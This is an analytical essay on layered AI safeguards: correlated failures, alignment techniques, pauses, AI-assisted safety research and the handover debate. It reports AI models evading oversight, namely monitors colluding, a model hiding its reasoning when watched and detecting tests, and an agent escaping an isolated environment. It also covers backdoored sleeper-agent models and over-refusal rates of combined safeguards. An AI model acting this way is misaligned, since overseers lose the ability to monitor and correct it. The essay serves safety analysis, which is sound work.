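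The same report cautions that layered protection mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put this more strongly, calling such methods "not generally sufficient" for complex systemic risks. These risks come from how a whole society uses AI, such as critical industries depending on a few companies' models. They can cause harm even when every safeguard works as designed, so there may be no gap for another safeguard to cover. Großmann's example of well-behaved systems that interact badly is a similar problem.

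Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), has the same limit. It concentrates on misuse and misalignment and leaves out "structural risks", meaning harms that nobody could prevent by changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards. Against misuse, it proposes training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users, restricting dangerous abilities to vetted customers and protecting the model weights from theft.

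One proposal has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model to pursue the right goals, using other AI systems to point out flaws that a human supervisor would miss. The second assumes that this training has failed, so the developer treats the model like an employee who may be working against the company. It limits the model's access, keeps logs and monitors what the model does. A monitor that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one.

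These two defences act at different points, but if the company uses similar AI systems to train the model and to monitor it, both depend on those systems being honest. Shah and colleagues therefore say that anyone arguing that monitoring is sufficient should account for collusion, in which a misaligned monitor deliberately fails to report what it detects.

### When safeguards fail together

If two safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If they always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10 percent of the time, so the second safeguard adds nothing.

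Most real pairs are probably somewhere in between. Correlated failure is the tendency of several safeguards to fail under the same conditions, and the correlation coefficient ρ measures how strong it is. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a paper on using several AI models to check each decision, defines ρ for two checkers as the covariance of their failures divided by the square root of the product of their variances. A safeguard that fails with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). When both safeguards have the same *p*, the definition can be rearranged to give

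chance that both fail = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

For safeguards that fail 10 percent of the time, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Both fail, if each fails 10% of the time | Both fail, if each fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

A small correlation between failures raises the joint failure rate proportionally more when the safeguards are good. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the rate for the weaker pair, but makes it about 11 times as high for the better pair.

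If the two safeguards' failures have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the second fails in 55 percent of the cases where the first has failed. The second matters only when the first fails, so a new safeguard is most useful if it works in cases where the existing ones fail.

A less reliable safeguard can be the better one to add if its failures overlap less with those of the existing safeguard. Suppose a company has one safeguard that fails 10 percent of the time and can afford one more. The first option fails only 5 percent of the time, but four-fifths of its failures occur where the existing safeguard also fails. The second fails 20 percent of the time, independently of the existing one. Both safeguards would fail together 4 percent of the time with the first option and 2 percent of the time with the second.

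Safeguard failures are often correlated because one condition defeats many safeguards at once. Suppose each safeguard fails 1 percent of the time in ordinary conditions, which hold 90 percent of the time. In the remaining 10 percent, perhaps because the model has learned to deceive its developers, each fails 91 percent of the time. Each safeguard then fails 10 percent of the time overall. Ten such safeguards would all fail together about 3.9 percent of the time, even if their failures were independent within each set of conditions. If their failures were independent overall, at the same 10 percent rate, all ten would fail together only once in ten billion times. A company that tested the safeguards only in ordinary conditions would see almost no sign of the problem.

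### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for conditions that could defeat several alignment techniques. They chose seven techniques:

- **Human feedback.** People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.
- **AI feedback.** Another AI does the rating, following principles that people wrote.
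- **Weak-to-strong training.** A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
- **Debate.** Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.
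- **Scientist AI.** Developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals in the world.
- **Iterated amplification.** A person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, trains a stronger system on the combined result, and repeats the process.

Dung and Mai then considered seven failure modes. The first is that developers are unwilling or unable to accept the "safety tax", meaning what they must give up to make a system safe, which often includes some performance. The second is that AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps. The third is that, early in training, models start pretending to be aligned. The fourth is that AI systems used to check each other collude against the people using them.

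The fifth condition is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave well beyond that task. The sixth is that checking work isn't much easier than doing it. The seventh is that a model learns dangerous lessons from its alignment training, such as behaving well only in situations that resemble it.

For each technique, Dung and Mai used published research and their own reasoning about how the technique works to judge whether each condition would create a non-negligible chance of failure. Human feedback, for instance, has trouble with extremely capable systems because people can't reward true statements if they can't tell which statements are true. Debate is meant for systems more capable than their judges, but Dung and Mai doubt that it would keep working if the gap in ability grew indefinitely, since a gorilla couldn't judge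 a debate between humans in any format.

The table gives their answers, with "yes" where the technique is vulnerable.

| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme or sudden ability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking is hard | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
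| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | yes | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

(These answers follow the paper's discussion of each technique. Its own summary table is more favourable to iterated amplification, which it marks as safe from deception and collusion, and leaves open whether extreme ability would defeat Scientist AI.)

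Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the three techniques that fit most easily into current training, and they share almost all their weaknesses. A company that uses all three therefore has fewer effective safeguards than it appears to. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these techniques alone carries a high risk.

They want AI companies to find out whether debate and representation engineering work together, since the two have nearly opposite weaknesses, and whether debate can be added to normal training. Scientist AI avoids many of the weaknesses that the other techniques share, but it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Companies racing each other are unlikely to accept that, so they suggest that publicly funded projects develop it. They also want more research into how models generalise from alignment training, since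 six of the seven techniques depend on it. More generally, they would often favour a technique that fails differently from the others over one that fails less often. Some methods could also be kept in reserve, such as training systems not to resist shutdown, in case that resistance becomes a serious problem.

Dung and Mai's analysis is conceptual, not a measurement, and they call it exploratory. A "yes" in the table may mean a small chance of failure or a near certainty, so nobody can calculate ρ from the table. Two techniques can be vulnerable to the same condition but fail in different cases. Techniques with different weaknesses can also fail together if the conditions thatexpose those weaknesses tend to occur together. For example, a sudden jump in ability might also make models better at deception.

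The safety tax also differs from the other conditions because it can keep a layer from being added, rather than cause it to fail. A company that won't pay for Scientist AI relies entirely on cheaper techniques. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, so their results mostly concern Google DeepMind's first line of defence and don't show how often the second line would fail at the same time.

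### What researchers have measured

One experiment that Dung and Mai cite comes closer to measuring a joint failure. In 2024, Hubinger and his colleagues trained models to misbehave whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger. They then trained the models with human feedback, on examples of good behaviour, and against attacks. Even together, these methods could fail to remove the hidden behaviour. Several standard techniques can therefore fail to fix the same problem, although the researchers had planted this one deliberately.

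Software engineers encountered correlated failure long before it became a concern for AI safeguards. To make a program more reliable, they sometimes have separate teams write their own versions, hoping the teams won't make the same mistakes. According to the review of earlier work in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), Knight and Leveson tested this approach and found that the versions did not fail independently. The same review cites measurements of correlated errors among language models from different companies. Using a monitor from a different company may therefore reduce shared errors without eliminating them. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* recommends assuming, in the absence of better evidence, that models from the same family may fail together every time.

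*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards against attempts to make a chatbot answer harmful requests. The safeguards included text filters, a safety classifier and probes of the model's internal state. The researchers couldn't establish whether safeguards that work in similar ways fail together, because a different pair appeared related when they labelled the results differently.

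The result was clearer for the opposite error, refusing harmless requests. The strictest single safeguard refused 39 percent of the harmless test prompts. If the seven safeguards had made their mistakes independently, together they would have refused 81 percent. They often refused the same prompts, so the actual figure was 60 percent. This overlap helps because any one safeguard can block a request. But a safeguard unlike the others, which is the most useful kind against attacks, tends to refuse harmless requests that the others would have allowed.

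When the researchers ran all seven safeguards as one system, it refused 83 percent of the harmless prompts. That was more than if the safeguards had worked independently, because they affected one another. On a separate set of harmless requests, the system refused 99.5 percent, which would make it unusable as a product. These figures come from single requests to a chatbot and may not apply to agents that work for hours. But they show why a company needs to test its safeguards together, since even exact measurements of each one and of their overlap would have given the wrong combined refusal rate.

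### Many checks and repeated attempts

In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman proposes a strategy built on fallible checks, named after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. He doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough, soon enough, to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed, but he thinks developers can still catch a failed attempt and try again.

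Developers would train a model in the usual way and audit it at several points with many methods, including examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training, change what seemed responsible and retrain. Once the model appeared aligned, they would release it and keep monitoring it, looking for the cause again if new signs appeared. Anthropic did something like this on a small scale with Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions, found that the model was cheating on coding tasks, and partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

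The strategy depends on the hypotheses that the warning signs will stop after a fairly small number of attempts, and that when they stop, the model is very likely to be aligned. Bowman says that if attempts keep failing in consistent ways, the developers should give up on the loop, change plans, and explain as well as they can why alignment doesn't seem tractable. They also shouldn't simply retrain and carry on if a warning sign casts doubt on the checks themselves.

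If developers keep trying until a model passes the checks, they may eventually accept one that is merely good at passing them. Bowman calls this problem selection pressure. Suppose an aligned model always passes and a misaligned one passes 1 percent of the time. If half of all attempts produce an aligned model, developers will need about two attempts on average, and a model that passes has only a 1 percent chance of being misaligned. If just one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, they will need about 50 attempts, and that chance rises to about 50 percent.

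The checks are equally good in both cases, so a long run of failures should make developers less confident in the model that finally passes. The example assumes that they learn nothing between attempts. If they correct the real cause each time, their chances improve, but if they only remove the visible symptom, the checks become less informative. Bowman thinks that with excellent and varied checks, developers might repeat the loop thousands of times without weakening the checks much. With only two or three checks, a handful of attempts could be too many. This is his judgement, and nobody has tested it on a dangerous model.

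### A threat that looks for the gaps

Reason developed his model for accidents. Perneger (2005) explains in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* that the holes open and close at random, and that the model draws attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". Unlike an accident, a criminal or a misaligned AI could look for the cases in which every safeguard fails, and low correlation between failures would then offer less protection than the arithmetic suggests.

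Suppose two independent safeguards fail together on 1 percent of attempts. Someone who can make 100 unrelated attempts without penalty has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Someone who learns from each attempt could do better.

One reply is that a failed attempt can prevent further attempts. If developers detect every failed attempt and cut off the attacker's access after the first, the chance of ever succeeding is back to 1 percent. This works better against a misaligned model than against a human criminal, who may return under another name. When developers catch one copy of a model misbehaving, they can withdraw or retrain every copy. But the attacker can keep trying if the company doesn't act on the alarm.

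Bowman also argues that an AI of roughly human ability would find it extremely hard to evade half a dozen good checks at once. It would have to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning, hide them from researchers examining its internal state, and distinguish real opportunities to misbehave from many artificial ones. He doesn't claim that this is impossible. He wants a separate team, with full knowledge of the checks, to build deliberately misaligned models that might get past them. If the team succeeds, the developers know what to repair. If it fails, they have only indirect evidence of safety, because many other misaligned models are possible.

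Shah and colleagues would likewise give their testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for an attacker's greater effort. They would also keep the testers separate from the safeguards' designers, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. These measures make the tests more realistic, but they can't protect against an attacker who avoids the safeguards altogether, for instance by using another company's poorly protected model.

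### Safeguards that weaken as models improve

The measured rate at which today's safeguards all fail together may not hold for the next model. A partial measure should therefore also be judged on its durability, meaning how much of its protection will remain as models improve and whether anyone will notice when that protection is gone.

Safeguards differ a great deal in how well they hold up as AI improves. Human feedback gets worse as models do work that people can't judge. Limits on what an agent can access should stay effective longer, but a more capable agent may find weaknesses that its developers missed. Shah and colleagues expect monitoring to improve with AI, because a better model can also be a better monitor. This works only if the monitor is trustworthy and keeps up with the model it monitors.

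Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its plan will work indefinitely. The company assumes that AI's general abilities won't make large jumps without correspondingly large increases in computing power and research effort. If so, developers could test their safeguards on each new model and prepare for the next few steps, leaving much more powerful systems for later. Even under this assumption, progress could be very fast in calendar time, so the company may have only weeks to replace a safeguard that has stopped working.

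Several safeguards can also weaken together because they depend on the same feature of current models. Bowman notes that many of his checks, both before and after release, work better when a model's written reasoning is transparent. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its models had become harder to monitor. If four independent safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. If a change in the models raises each failure rate to 30 percent, all four fail together 81 times as often, even though each safeguard still works 70 percent of the time.

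Bowman expects his strategy to work only up to some level of AI capability. A system much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might get past the checks in ways no human tester could have thought of, so passing them would be weaker evidence of alignment. He thinks capability tests, red teaming and warning signs from earlier models would help developers judge when they were near that point, though he admits this wouldn't be easy. He hopes that by then trustworthy AI systems of about human ability will be doing much of the safety research, so the bumpers need to work only until those systems can help build something better.

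## Measures whose value lies in what they make possible later

The value of Bowman's strategy depends partly on what AI systems later achieve in safety research. Two other measures, delaying powerful models and using AI to do safety research, depend even more on later work. A delay makes a model safer only if someone uses the extra time well, and the research doesn't protect anyone until it produces something developers can apply.

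### Intermediate goals and the next step

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a way to think about such measures in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) by separating the problem from civilisation's competence to deal with it. The problem consists of technical facts nobody can change, such as whether ordinary training tends to produce scheming models. Competence is the range of possible problems that civilisation would handle without losing control of AI.

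The chance of avoiding failure is then the average of people's chances of handling each version of the problem, weighted by how likely that version is. Carlsmith concludes that people should improve competence wherever this raises the average most, rather than try to guarantee safety in every version. A developer who insists on provable safety may neglect less rigorous methods that would probably work. Someone who prepares for a world where any old iPhone can run a misaligned superintelligence may end up supporting a coercive world government. But Carlsmith also finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the problem is extremely hard, and he dislikes approaches that amount to planning to die if it is.

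Competence depends mainly on three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development would be. Capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it.

Carlsmith compares AI development to an expedition into a dark cave, where slime releases poison gas if anyone touches it. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear. Standing still doesn't remove any slime, but an expedition that can't stop will walk into it however good its heat lamp is. If there are several expeditions, one team's caution may not be enough.

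Carlsmith calls intermediate goals "waystations". His examples include a global pause in frontier AI development, a safe AI that does alignment research, and "enhanced" human labour. Such labour could come from human brains emulated in software, which would think fast and could be copied but would start with human motivations. As he understands MIRI's strategy, it aims first for a global pause and then for enhanced human labour. Other waystations include a breakthrough in interpretability, a powerful coalition of countries concerned about safety, and a standoff in which rival countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

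People who reach a waystation still have to decide where to go next, and Carlsmith says it should be clear why a good waystation makes the rest of the path easier. This suggests that supporters of any intermediate goal should be able to name the next step, explain why reaching the goal makes that step easier, and give a reason to think the favourable conditions will last long enough to take it. MIRI's strategy has a next step, brain emulation, but that might take decades, and the pause would have to last as long.

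Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a global pause by 10 percentage points. If a pause would raise the chance of survival from 60 to 90 percent, the campaign adds 3 percentage points to the chance of survival. The campaign adds nothing if everyone would resume development after the pause with no new knowledge or institutions.

A reader of the essay suggested distinguishing waystations from an "endgame", a state in which the risk stays negligible indefinitely, or at least long enough for humanity to plan its future carefully. A ban on superintelligence would be an endgame if it could hold forever, but it would need a next step if it were likely to collapse after ten years. Supporters of a ban therefore have to say how long they expect it to last.

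*A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2023) divides the task into two stages. The first is the initial alignment problem, which is to build safe, very powerful AI of roughly human level. The second is the deployment problem, which is to stop anyone from deploying dangerous AI once safe AI is possible, and includes keeping AI aligned as it goes beyond human level. After the first stage, the clear next step is to use the safe systems to do alignment research, assess threats, and help write and enforce standards. A small lead for careful developers could then grow into a large one.

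Karnofsky, who discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic, prefers a "playbook" to a plan. A plan suggests that people will certainly fail unless they achieve several specific things, but he sees a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even without much more effort than in 2023. His playbook consists of alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. He says each can help even if the others are badly neglected.

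Karnofsky's own examples suggest that the measures depend on each other more than this. A careful company with a lead of several months could use it to do a huge amount of automated alignment research. But it would lose the lead if a rival stole its model, and the research would achieve little if earlier researchers had left the AI systems nothing useful to build on. Karnofsky is more hopeful about automating a line of research when people have already done more of the work.

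### What a year's delay is worth

A year's delay is worth what people do in it, less what it costs. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, and a year of good safety work would remove a quarter of it. If people use the whole year well, 15 percent remains. If they don't use it at all, the risk stays at 20 percent. In general, if they do *u* years' worth of good work,

remaining risk = 20% × 0.75^*u*.

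Half a year's worth therefore leaves about 17.3 percent.

A delay may also let a less careful rival get ahead. Suppose a year's delay creates a 10 percent chance of that happening, and the risk of catastrophe is 40 percent if it does.

| How people use the year | Risk if the delay costs nothing | Risk if a rival may get ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | 15% | 17.5% |
| Half | 17.3% | 19.6% |
| Not at all | 20% | 22% |

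With no delay the risk is 20 percent, so an unused year of delay now makes things worse. The delay reduces the risk only if people do at least 0.41 years (about five months) of good work. The table also leaves out harms of delay other than catastrophe, such as later cures for diseases. Amodei, who favours slowing down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

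Cutting the risk by a quarter is an average over different versions of the problem. The example below gives the same totals.

| How hard alignment is | Probability | Risk without delay | Risk after a well-used year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Moderately hard | 30% | 20% | 8% |
| Very hard | 20% | 65% | 58% |
| Overall | | 20% | 15% |

Most of the benefit comes from the middle case, where a year of work substantially reduces the risk. After that year, more than three-quarters of the remaining risk comes from the very hard case. A second year of the same work would probably remove less than a quarter of it, so people might need to work on something else.

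Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, claims that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He gives no figures. At the rate in the example, two well-used years would reduce a 20 percent risk to 11.25 percent.

His reason is that current models are capable enough to be worth studying. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could say what they would do with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he writes, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". According to The Indian Express, he wants to use the time for alignment, interpretability, testing, and better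 operations at AI companies.

Amodei applies much the same test as Carlsmith, and it is a good test for any pause. But when he applies it to 2023, he considers only research on the models themselves. Governments could have used a pause then to hire experts and write laws, and companies could have used it to improve their security. His case for slowing down now also assumes that lessons from current models will apply to much stronger ones, which Soares doubts.

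The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) describes how AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months. Researchers would probably learn more from a year spent studying models from the middle of that period than from a year spent studying today's, which is an argument for saving the delay until then.

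Paul Christiano thinks developers who had built very powerful AI couldn't stop there unless they had prepared for it, because thieves might take the model, or the techniques for building it, while they delayed deployment. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a set of lectures, he argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down or stop later, when it matters most. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

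In the earlier example, Christiano would use the first delay to make the second one less risky. If better security cuts the rival's chance of getting ahead from 10 to 2 percent, a later, fully used year of delay leaves a risk of 15.5 percent instead of 17.5 percent. The first delay is then useful even if nobody learns anything new about alignment during it.

A single company would struggle to achieve a delay of a year or two. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026), reports Amodei's view that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. A company that waited a year alone would lose its lead, and the dangerous level of AI would arrive at about the same time. So the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when AI above a given level of capability is developed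 anywhere in a country, or in the world. Amodei wants to coordinate with other companies and then with China, while restricting chip exports to widen the American lead.

### What the companies did with their pauses

AI companies showed restraint several times in 2026, mostly for weeks at a time. OpenAI quarantined the model weights and delayed the relevant training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* (2026). In August, OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. It used the pause to tighten security and run more safety tests.

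Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that the tests showed Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. In Carlsmith's terms, the pause improved risk evaluation but didn't lead to restraint. The security improvements may still have justified pausing for a few weeks.

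In September an OpenAI agent reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI paused its frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards. Later that month it halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of unauthorised behaviour. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) lists this among a series of incidents at several companies. Withholding a model from release protects the public from it, but doesn't necessarily slow AI research, because the company can keep using it internally.

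Anthropic's delay was different because, Amodei says, no incident prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that he still considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but thinks companies need to slow down.

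Mathur describes how Anthropic is using the time. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to work such as alignment and security, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It has set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and is revising its training data and reinforcement learning environments to improve alignment. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

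If every developer had waited six weeks and used the time fully, the risk in the example would have fallen from 20 to about 19.3 percent. One company waiting alone would probably achieve much less. The staff change may matter more than the delay, since those employees can keep working on safety after January. Their work on security could also reduce the downsides of a later, longer delay, as Christiano recommends.

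Two details make the delay harder to assess. Mynavi News (2026) reports that Anthropic will postpone training again if its safety and security improvements are inadequate in January. Tying the delay to a result is better than setting a fixed date, but Anthropic itself will judge the result. The company is also continuing small-scale research and development. If that work produces better training methods, the next model may be more capable than it would have been in November. Christiano's proposal addresses this by pausing algorithmic progress too, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

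Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a record-setting model. During that time, nobody may use the model for research aimed at making the next generation more capable, but staff may use it for safety and security research if the company has found it safe to use internally. The wait gives people time to examine the model before anyone uses it to help build its successor, and Amodei wants the law to require a longer one.

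Most of this work fixed weaknesses in how companies handle the models they already have. That is useful, but it is little evidence for Amodei's larger claim that an extra year or two of alignment research would make far more powerful systems safe.

### Using AI to do the safety research

The argument for using AI to do safety research is that there are few human researchers and little time. According to GovAI, only thousands of people work on frontier AI research. Since AI systems can be copied and run in parallel, automating that work could add the equivalent of millions more. If AI speeds up the work that makes AI dangerous, safety researchers may also have to use AI to keep up.

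AI agents are already doing a growing amount of the work in AI research in general. The UK's AI Security Institute described this trend in a letter to the prime minister on 30 November. According to Inc. Russia (2026), each OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work per day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

Safety research may gain less from AI than capability research does. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, reports that when researchers asked Claude to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anyone can check such a result by running the code, but we have no similarly quick way to check a claim that a superintelligence will remain aligned.

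Suppose people working without AI would need five years to build a dangerous AI, and also five years to find a way to make it safe. AI then speeds up all the work tenfold, except for checks that people have to do themselves. Those checks make up a fifth of the safety research and none of the capability research. The dangerous AI now arrives after six months, but the safety research takes almost 17 months, including 12 months of checks. Although AI has sped up both, the safety research now finishes nearly 11 months too late. Delaying the dangerous AI by that long would close the gap, so gaining time and using AI for safety research work better together than separately.

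A more basic difficulty is that the argument can become circular. Developers want an AI to help them establish whether a more powerful AI is trustworthy, but they can rely on its answer only if they already know that the helper is honest and good at the work. Hobbhahn's minimum conditions of January 2025 include the requirement that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research not be scheming successfully.

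The helper could also mislead people without any hidden plan. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and sometimes cheat or lie to get them, and that punishing the cheating sometimes only trains them to cheat more cleverly. Such a model might write alignment research that is wrong but convinces its reviewers. The developers would then have a lot of persuasive research and no good way to tell which parts are correct.

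One way to avoid this circularity is to give AI only work that people can check without trusting it. In security, for example, if an AI claims to have found a way into a computer system, an engineer can try it, then try it again after the repair. Much experimental work on alignment can be partly checked this way, because people can repeat an experiment even if an AI designed it. The approach is weakest for the hardest questions, where the important results may be arguments that no person can fully judge.

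Karnofsky proposes making the first AI helper safe by ordinary means. If developers can train an AI of roughly human level with very accurate feedback, so that it has few or no chances to score well by deceiving its supervisors, he thinks there is a fair chance it will do what they intend. People could then establish for themselves that the helper is trustworthy, while they can still follow its work. His proposal depends on a period in which AI is capable enough to help but weak enough for people to check. He thinks that period might last only months, but that could be long enough for AI systems to do a lot of work.

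After that, each AI would help to make its successor safe. The AI Security Institute warns that if AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking, and the errors those systems miss may affect the next generation of models. Suppose each generation has a 5 percent chance of introducing a serious fault that no later generation detects. After ten generations, the chance of at least one such fault is about 40 percent. Both figures would be lower if later systems caught more of the earlier faults, but a system is less likely to catch a fault it has inherited.

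The approach can still be useful despite this circularity. People in many fields rely safely on instruments they can't fully verify, because they test them against cases where they already know the answer. Developers can test an AI researcher the same way, and people have begun to experiment with automated alignment research. But the known cases will be easier than the unknown ones, so good results on them don't show how far to trust the AI on questions that nobody else can answer.

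### The dispute over handover

At some point people may no longer be able to do or check the work themselves. Putting AI systems in charge of it is called handover, and it became the subject of a public dispute in autumn 2026. The term can mean that a company hands over its research, so that AI systems design and check their successors, or that humanity hands over its larger decisions, so that AI systems in effect govern.

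Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, discusses the first. She writes that OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI to do most AI development soon, leaving people to read experiment results and review reports written by AI systems. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes the second. An employee of a large AI company told her that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option after superintelligence and feared extinction more. She found that many people in San Francisco considered such rule one of the better outcomes.

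Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, collected several responses in December 2026. Apollo Research, the organisation Hobbhahn leads, warned about the risks of a handover. Jan Leike of Anthropic rejected what the policy writer Dean Ball had called a "silent consensus" in favour of handover. Axios had described the view that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI as common inside Anthropic, and reported that executives at other companies were criticising it.

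Amodei replied that turning governance over to AI is "a terrible idea". He compared it to autocracy, whose supporters have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He wrote that even if this were true, people shouldn't give up legitimacy or self-determination for such decisions.

He welcomes AI that designs a cancer drug or writes a complete piece of software, but thinks AI that builds its own successors may need limits. Anthropic thinks it would probably be unsafe to let Claude develop one frontier model after another by itself, without "meaningful human supervision or understanding". He calls AI an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research, but one that needs caution because people may not be able to trust its work. He therefore accepts that the circularity problem is real, and he clearly rejects a handover of government.

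Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to a counterexample Mowshowitz could find was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation that Amodei didn't give. The views of Amodei's colleagues help predict what Anthropic will do, but they aren't good evidence that he is misrepresenting his own.

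The more important uncertainty is what "meaningful" supervision requires. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, told Cybernews that engineers can become "rubber stamps" when they can't check the work of AI agents in time. A company could keep a person in charge of every project and still have handed over the research to AI if that person approves reports they can't evaluate. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" thinks a handoff is easy to oppose in principle, but that competition pushes organisations to give more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals.

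Boaz Barak proposes keeping people in control. As Mowshowitz describes it, people would use AI to monitor and control other AI, and aligned systems would stay far enough ahead to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak says this won't succeed on the current path. It would require a cap on the rate of AI progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

Mowshowitz concludes that "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that handover is a bad solution, but have no better plan than to improve current methods gradually and hope. The alternatives he has seen seem to him worse or too unstable to last. The only one he considers no more doomed than handover is not building superintelligent AI.

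His verdict is hard to dispute as a description of where the companies are going. Amodei says that people should keep making the important decisions, but he doesn't say how they would do so once AI understands those decisions far better than they do. Barak has a more definite idea of the goal, but no way to impose the cap it needs. Mowshowitz's alternative would need worldwide enforcement, which is at least as hard as imposing a cap. Unless it was permanent, it would also need a next step.

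The lack of a next step is a more serious objection to a handover to AI systems than to a delay. People who waste a delay lose time and perhaps a lead, but they can still decide what to do afterwards. If they put AI systems in charge of the research, or of larger decisions, and were wrong to trust them, they may not be able to take back control. They therefore need much stronger evidence before a handover than before a delay.

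A handover may also happen without anyone deciding on it, as companies automate one task after another. Apollo Research wants governments to require reports on how much of AI development has been automated. Anthropic already reports that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. But such figures come mostly from companies' own assessments. A government would also need to know how much of the AI's work people at the company had checked, and whether they could continue the research without it.

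## What is needed and what is politically achievable

Governments can make AI companies report how much of their research AI systems do, but usually only by passing a law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal AI legislation has largely stalled in the United States. That may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, although President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Anyone who proposes a measure may therefore have to choose between one strong enough to prevent a catastrophe and one that governments would adopt.

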